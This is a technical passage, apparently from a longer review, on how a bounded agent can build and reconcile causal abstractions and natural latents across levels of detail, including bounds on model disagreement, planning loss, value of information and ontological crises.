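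Causal order also doesn't settle what an intervention will do. If LDL and HDL come from separate factors, LDL is before total cholesterol, which is before heart disease. That order seems right, but "raise total cholesterol" still doesn't specify how much LDL and HDL should each change.

### Several detailed models at once

An agent usually has detailed models of different parts of a system rather than a single hierarchy of models. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) defines how to fit several such models into one coarser model. It drops the requirement that a detailed model cover every high-level variable.

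In their example, one group of researchers has modelled hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes, and another has modelled wolves, eagles, squirrels, red deer and fallow deer. To build a single model of predators, hunting, deer and squirrels, someone has to merge the two deer species so that the models can share a deer variable. This resembles the construction crew with a street map and a map of the water mains, except that the two models also differ in detail where they overlap.

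The models must share variables, because models with no variables in common give no information about how their variables depend on each other. But a shared variable doesn't guarantee consistency. Schooltink and Zennaro start from a type of abstraction that allows any function that reaches every high-level value, so they measure intervention consistency separately. For example, if the two species of deer eat different amounts of vegetation, "remove a hundred deer" is ambiguous in the same way as "raise total cholesterol".

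### Natural latents as candidate summaries

Researchers studying causal abstraction mostly start with a summary function and check whether it preserves the effects of interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they give no rule for choosing among the exact transformations of a model. Natural latents could help with this choice. Each latent in a stack is a function of its own group of variables, as constructive abstraction requires.

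Natural latents would also avoid the mistake about cholesterol. Total cholesterol can't be calculated from LDL or HDL alone, so it is not a natural latent over the two. If the observed variables are instead two blood samples from the same patient, each tested for both kinds, the samples share the separate amounts of LDL and HDL. A natural latent over the samples would therefore keep the distinction between LDL and HDL, which matters for treatment.

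Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions, mediation and redundancy, depend only on the joint probability distribution, so they can't guarantee anything about interventions. For example, if a machine has two dials that always show the same number, that number is an exact natural latent over the dials. The first dial might turn the second through a shaft, or a hidden signal might drive each dial separately. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but turning the first dial by hand would move the second only if the shaft connects them.

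If someone forces the first dial to 7, the version with the shaft shows 7 on both dials, which amounts to setting the latent to 7. In the version with the hidden signal, the second dial still shows the old number. An agent who reads the latent from the first dial will then think it has changed, while one who reads it from the second will think it hasn't, even though their latents were perfectly interchangeable before the intervention. A factored space doesn't distinguish the two versions either, since a single factor can determine both dials in each.

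The closure condition in the previous section suggests a test. Suppose a latent is exactly natural over two parts before an act, and the act does not depend on their state. The act has a matching high-level act, possibly with a random outcome, if the two parts still agree on the latent's value afterwards and each part's earlier state predicts that value as well as both parts' earlier states together do. The second requirement ensures, as before, that the latent's original value determines the forecast.

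The shaft passes this test, but the hidden signal fails its first requirement. To apply the test, an agent needs to know what happens after each intervention, either from experiments or from a causal model. The joint distribution that defines the natural latent isn't enough, because it describes the dials only when nobody has touched them.

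## How a bounded agent could use levels that disagree

A detailed weather model may give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, while a table of past years gives 40%. An agent that keeps both has two levels that disagree about the same event. The translation theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that both models give the observed variables the same probabilities. A bounded agent's models will rarely agree exactly, because the agent lacks the time to derive the coarse model from the fine one.

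### How much disagreement translation can survive

For small disagreements, Wentworth and Lorell prove a lemma they call factorization transfer. Let Q be one model's distribution over some variables, and suppose it fits a Bayes net exactly. Let P be another model's distribution over the same variables. Then P fits the same net with an error of at most

D(P ‖ Q)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of bits by which an observation favours P over Q if P is right. The lemma holds because the distribution built from P's conditional probabilities is the closest to P of all the distributions that fit the net.

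For example, two offices share a heating system, and a panel in each shows whether the heating is on and whether that office's light is on. In the coarse model, Q, the heating and the two lights are each on half the time, independently of one another, so the state of the heating is an exact natural latent over the two panels. The fine model, P, includes the staff's habits, which make the lights match 60% of the time. The divergence is 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits, so by the lemma the heating still mediates between the panels to within 0.029 bits, which is also the true error. Either panel still shows the state of the heating exactly, so any fine-level latent that mediates exactly between the panels also determines that state.

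If the heating is on 70% of the time in the fine model, the divergence rises to 0.148 bits, but the true mediation error remains 0.029 bits. Disagreement about how the panels are related once the heating is known affects how well the latent mediates, but disagreement about how often the heating is on does not.

The lemma fails if the fine model allows something that the coarse model rules out. Suppose that, in the fine model, the second panel replaces its heating reading with a coin flip 1% of the time. The panels then sometimes contradict each other, which has zero probability in the coarse model, so the divergence is infinite even though little has changed. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) calculates that a fair bit and a copy with this much noise still share 0.955 bits.

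Starting with a coarse model that allows for faults, so that its latent is only approximately natural, may not avoid this. Wentworth and Lorell had already found in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that approximate latents can change completely between models with a modest divergence. In their example, the observed variables are the input and output of a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

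About 50 bits of evidence would be enough to convert either agent to the other's view, so the divergence is about 50 bits in each direction. But their latents differ by a million bits. For the first agent, the whole input is a natural latent with an error of less than a billionth of a bit, while for the second, a constant is just as good.

One possible repair is to measure disagreement differently. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event. For the channel, d is almost 1, because one agent expects the output to equal the input and the other does not. If d is small, a latent with k bits that is a function of the observed variables keeps nearly the same redundancy errors. By a standard bound, each can rise by at most

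k × d + h(d)

where h(d) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability d. With d = 0.01 and a one-bit latent, the increase is at most 0.09 bits. If the coarse model's redundancy errors were 0.01 bits, they are at most 0.10 bits in the fine model, and any exact mediator there determines the latent to within about 0.2 bits. For a million-bit latent, the same bound allows an increase of 10,000 bits. An agent can therefore tolerate slight disagreement about small summaries far more safely than about large ones.

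Wentworth and Lorell preferred to keep the divergence because they hoped to connect the theory to thermodynamics, so they looked for latents that change less between models. One method is to resample each variable given the others and use the results as the latent. In the channel example, the two agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but what a given latent value implies about the channel differs by only about 100 bits on average. In July 2024 they added a general bound for such latents. The bound gets worse as the number of variables grows, and they described it as mediocre.

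A commenter doubted that the sudden change was a fault, since a short paper that settles a dispute between two theories of the brain ought to change how its readers divide up the brain. The commenter also suggested that an agent should keep a probability and a separate set of latents for each theory, and never look for latents of the average over the theories. This works well for the channel, because both agents have the same two hypotheses, "copies" and "unrelated", with an exact natural latent under each, and disagree only about which hypothesis is likely.

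### Which level to use for a question

Even when its levels are consistent, an agent has to decide which of them a question requires. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, Ruthenis proposes that modelling part of a system requires only the factors above it in the hierarchy, which he calls an abstraction cone. In one of his examples, a city has six people, of whom three work at a company, three belong to a political movement, one does both, and one does neither. To model an employee who isn't in the movement, an agent needs the states of the city, its economy and the company, but not the movement. To model the person who does both, it needs all four. Similarly, someone modelling the Earth needs only a rough summary of the rest of the universe.

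This resembles the retrieval rule in condensation and has a similar limit. The factors record what variables share, so they cover the future only if future states are among the variables. If the movement calls a strike next week, the employee who avoids politics will be affected too. The factors also cannot contradict each other, because they all come from one probability distribution. The cone helps an agent leave out irrelevant topics, but it does not determine how accurately the agent must model the relevant ones.

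Accuracy matters because of the decisions that depend on it, and researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from rewards, have bounds for this. An agent plans with a coarse model and then acts in the world that the fine model describes. A reward one step later counts for γ times as much as a reward now, where γ is less than 1. To evaluate an act, the agent adds its immediate reward to γ times the expected value of the next coarse state. Let δ be the largest difference between this figure in the coarse model and the same figure calculated with the fine model's rewards and probabilities. The agent's plan then falls short of the best possible plan by at most

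2δ / (1 − γ)

The coarse model can overestimate the value of its own plan by at most δ at each step, which adds up to δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ). It can underestimate the value of the best plan by the same amount.

Losses add across a stack of levels. If level i's one-step error relative to the level below is at most δᵢ for every plan, the loss from planning at the top is at most 2(δ₁ + … + δₙ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can earn at most 10. If it plans at the top of three levels with an error of 0.01 each, it loses at most 0.6.

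The bound is much weaker when the coarse model's probabilities for the next state are wrong. An error of one percentage point in those probabilities can make δ as large as 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09, for a loss of up to 1.8 from a single level. With the same error and γ = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 198, which is useless because an agent can earn at most 100. A useful guarantee for long-term plans therefore requires very accurate levels.

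Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, also simplify the agent's acts. In a building, for example, the coarse states could be rooms, and the coarse acts could be ways of leaving a room, each made up of many steps. They give conditions under which such pairs of coarse states and acts can still express a nearly optimal plan, and show that, under further assumptions, the same holds for a hierarchy built from them. The result guarantees that such a plan exists, but the agent still has to find it.

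Levels can rank quite differently by value loss than by error in bits. The two halves of the six-toothed gear fail closure by 0.92 bits, but an agent loses nothing by using them if its choices do not depend on which half comes next. Conversely, leaving a hazard that occurs once in a thousand uses out of the coarse level adds at most 0.011 bits to the closure error. If each occurrence does as much harm as 10,000 uses do good, an agent that ignores the hazard loses, on average, ten times what it gains. An agent that chose its levels only by their errors in bits would keep the level that omits the hazard and reject the gear halves.

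### When to pay for the finer level

MIRI asks when an agent should switch to a more accurate model but doesn't propose a rule. A partial answer from decision theory is the value of information, which is how much better the agent expects to do if it can see a result before choosing.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to put the full water bottle in the freezer. Cleaning up a cracked bottle counts as a loss of 20 units, and leaving the bottle out counts as a loss of 1 because the water stays warm. If the coarse model gives a 10% chance of cracking, freezing the bottle has an expected loss of 2, so the agent leaves it out and loses 1. With a perfect fine model, it would leave the bottle out only in the 10% of cases where freezing would crack it, for an average loss of 0.1. Running that model is therefore worth up to 0.9 units. If the coarse model gives only a 0.1% chance of cracking, the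 agent freezes the bottle at an expected loss of 0.02, and the fine model can reduce that loss by at most 0.019.

Consulting the finer level is most useful when the stakes are high and the result could easily change the agent's choice. If no possible result would change the choice, consulting it doesn't help, however inaccurate the coarse level is.

But the agent calculates the value of information with the coarse model. The six-number model of a bottle's position gives no probability of cracking, so an agent that relied on it alone would see no reason to consult anything else. The agent needs a record of the conditions in which each model has failed, such as a note that models of rigid bottles are unreliable below freezing. This record can cover familiar dangers, but the agent's estimate of the value of information is least reliable in situations where the coarse model has never been tested.

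### Which model to revise

Some disagreement between levels is normal even if both are sound. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) studies two noisy views of the same thing, such as feeds from two cameras in one room, and assumes they are jointly normal. It measures how much each view adds to what the other reveals about a shared latent. As the views become almost identical, if a latent fully explains their agreement, at least one view still adds half a bit of information about it. If the latent may leave some agreement unexplained, the best balance still has errors of about a fifth of a bit.

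The half bit is easiest to see when an observer estimates a die's bias from a long run of rolls. Adding a second run of the same length halves the variance of her estimate, which gains her half a bit however long the runs are. Estimates that two levels make of the same quantity from separate data should therefore differ. For two batches of 1,000 flips of a fair coin, the proportions of heads typically differ by about 2.2 percentage points. An agent would have reason to revise something if the gap were ten points, but not if it were three.

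When the gap is too large to be noise, the coarser model is sometimes the better one. A detailed weather forecast is little use beyond about two weeks because small errors in the starting state grow so quickly, so the seasonal average is a better guide to a day a month away. An agent can compare the models by how well they predicted events that both cover. Suppose a simulation gives bottles a 30% chance of cracking in the freezer, while a record of similar bottles suggests 10%. If two of the next 20 bottles crack, the evidence favours the record by about 10 to 1. If six crack, it favours the simulation by about 22 to 1.

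If the record wins, the agent does not have to discard the simulation. Let y be the coarse state that a fine state x belongs to. The agent can set

P′(x) = P(x) × Q(y) / P(y)

where P is the fine model and Q the coarse one. Philosophers call this Jeffrey's rule. In the example, it divides the probability of every scenario with a crack by three and multiplies that of every other scenario by about 1.29. The levels now agree about cracking, and the simulation's account of where the bottle would crack is unchanged. Of all the changes that would make the levels agree, this one has the smallest divergence from the original simulation, 0.17 bits. If the simulation wins, the agent can simply replace the coarse probabilities with the ones the simulation implies.

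This assumes that the agent knows which fine states belong to which coarse state. Sometimes that assumption is wrong, as with the two diets that both counted as raising total cholesterol. If each model predicts its own measurements well but the models still conflict, the mistake is most likely in the translation between them. If the conflict would not change any decision, the agent can leave it unresolved.

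### When the lowest level is replaced

A new theory of physics can remove the variables that all the other levels are built on. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent that adopts a new model while its goals still refer to the states of the old one. He represents each model as a finite set of states, with probabilities for what each action does. He then looks for probabilistic translations between the two sets of states that approximately preserve the effects of actions. The agent can then value a new state at the average value of the old states it translates into.

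Preserving the effects of acts may not be enough to determine a unique translation between two models. Suppose an agent's old model of the gear has only two states, red and blue, which alternate, and the agent wants red at the top. Its new model has six numbered teeth. One translation maps the even teeth to red and another maps the odd teeth to red. Both preserve the motion exactly, but they give every tooth opposite values. A translation that makes each tooth red with probability one half also preserves the motion, but leaves the agent with no preference. To choose correctly, the agent has to connect both models to something it can observe, such as the colour it sees.

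Natural latents are defined in terms of observations. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use them to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory. They give the example of general relativity, which has to reproduce Newtonian gravity in the right conditions. If the translation theorem's conditions hold, it guarantees that the new theory's latents determine any natural latent in the old one.

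The history of heat fits this pattern. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid, caloric, that nobody could create or destroy. Two thermometers in the same bath give almost the same reading, so the temperature of the bath is an approximate natural latent over them. A later theory that explained this agreement had to include something that determines the temperature, and the theory of molecular motion does. It did not have to include anything that matched the amount of caloric in a body. Friction produces heat for as long as someone keeps rubbing, and the later theory has no conserved fluid.

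The guarantee holds only if the two theories make the same predictions about the chosen observations, but a new theory often replaces an old one because their predictions differ somewhere. General relativity predicts that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. If an astronomer can measure the orbit's direction with a typical error of one arcsecond, the divergence between the two predictions is about 0.13 bits after one year and over 1,300 bits after a century. A concept is more likely to survive if it is natural over observations for which the divergence is small, but the channel example showed that even this doesn't guarantee that an approximate latent will survive.

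The new theory's latents also have to mediate, and in quantum mechanics they may not. Physicists can prepare two particles so that measurements along the same direction always give opposite results, with both outcomes equally likely for each particle. Either result reveals the other, so the pair of results has an exact natural latent of one bit. But someone who knows the particles' joint quantum state completely still can't predict that bit. The results share the whole bit even given the state, so the state doesn't mediate between them and doesn't determine the old latent.

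*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* measures the length of descriptions, so it doesn't require matching probabilities. Two agents have the same data, as strings of bits, and the same universal computer. Each looks for a summary string that is part of a nearly shortest description of all the data together, and also of a nearly shortest description of each item separately. A short program can then compute either agent's summary from the other's. In the post's bar example, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and the bartender makes another of the same kind, because both have found nearly the same summary of the drinks in the bar.

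Two theories with different predictions can both meet these conditions, as long as both compress the existing data almost as well as possible. This requirement excludes many of the theories that science has replaced, because the new theory often allows a much shorter description of the same data. The worse the old theory compressed the data, the longer the program that recovers its summary may have to be.

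In a hierarchy that nests, an agent only has to translate the lowest surviving level into the new physics. If it can compute temperatures, pressures and winds from the new physics, it can still compute everything it used to compute from them, such as the position of a storm. Its old rules for predicting storms will also work as well as before.

New physics can nevertheless make new acts possible. Chemists treat the number of atoms of each element as fixed. Nuclear physics still determines those numbers, but putting uranium in a reactor changes them, and the old chemistry has no corresponding act. An agent could keep all its chemical variables and still have to add rules about what it can do with them.
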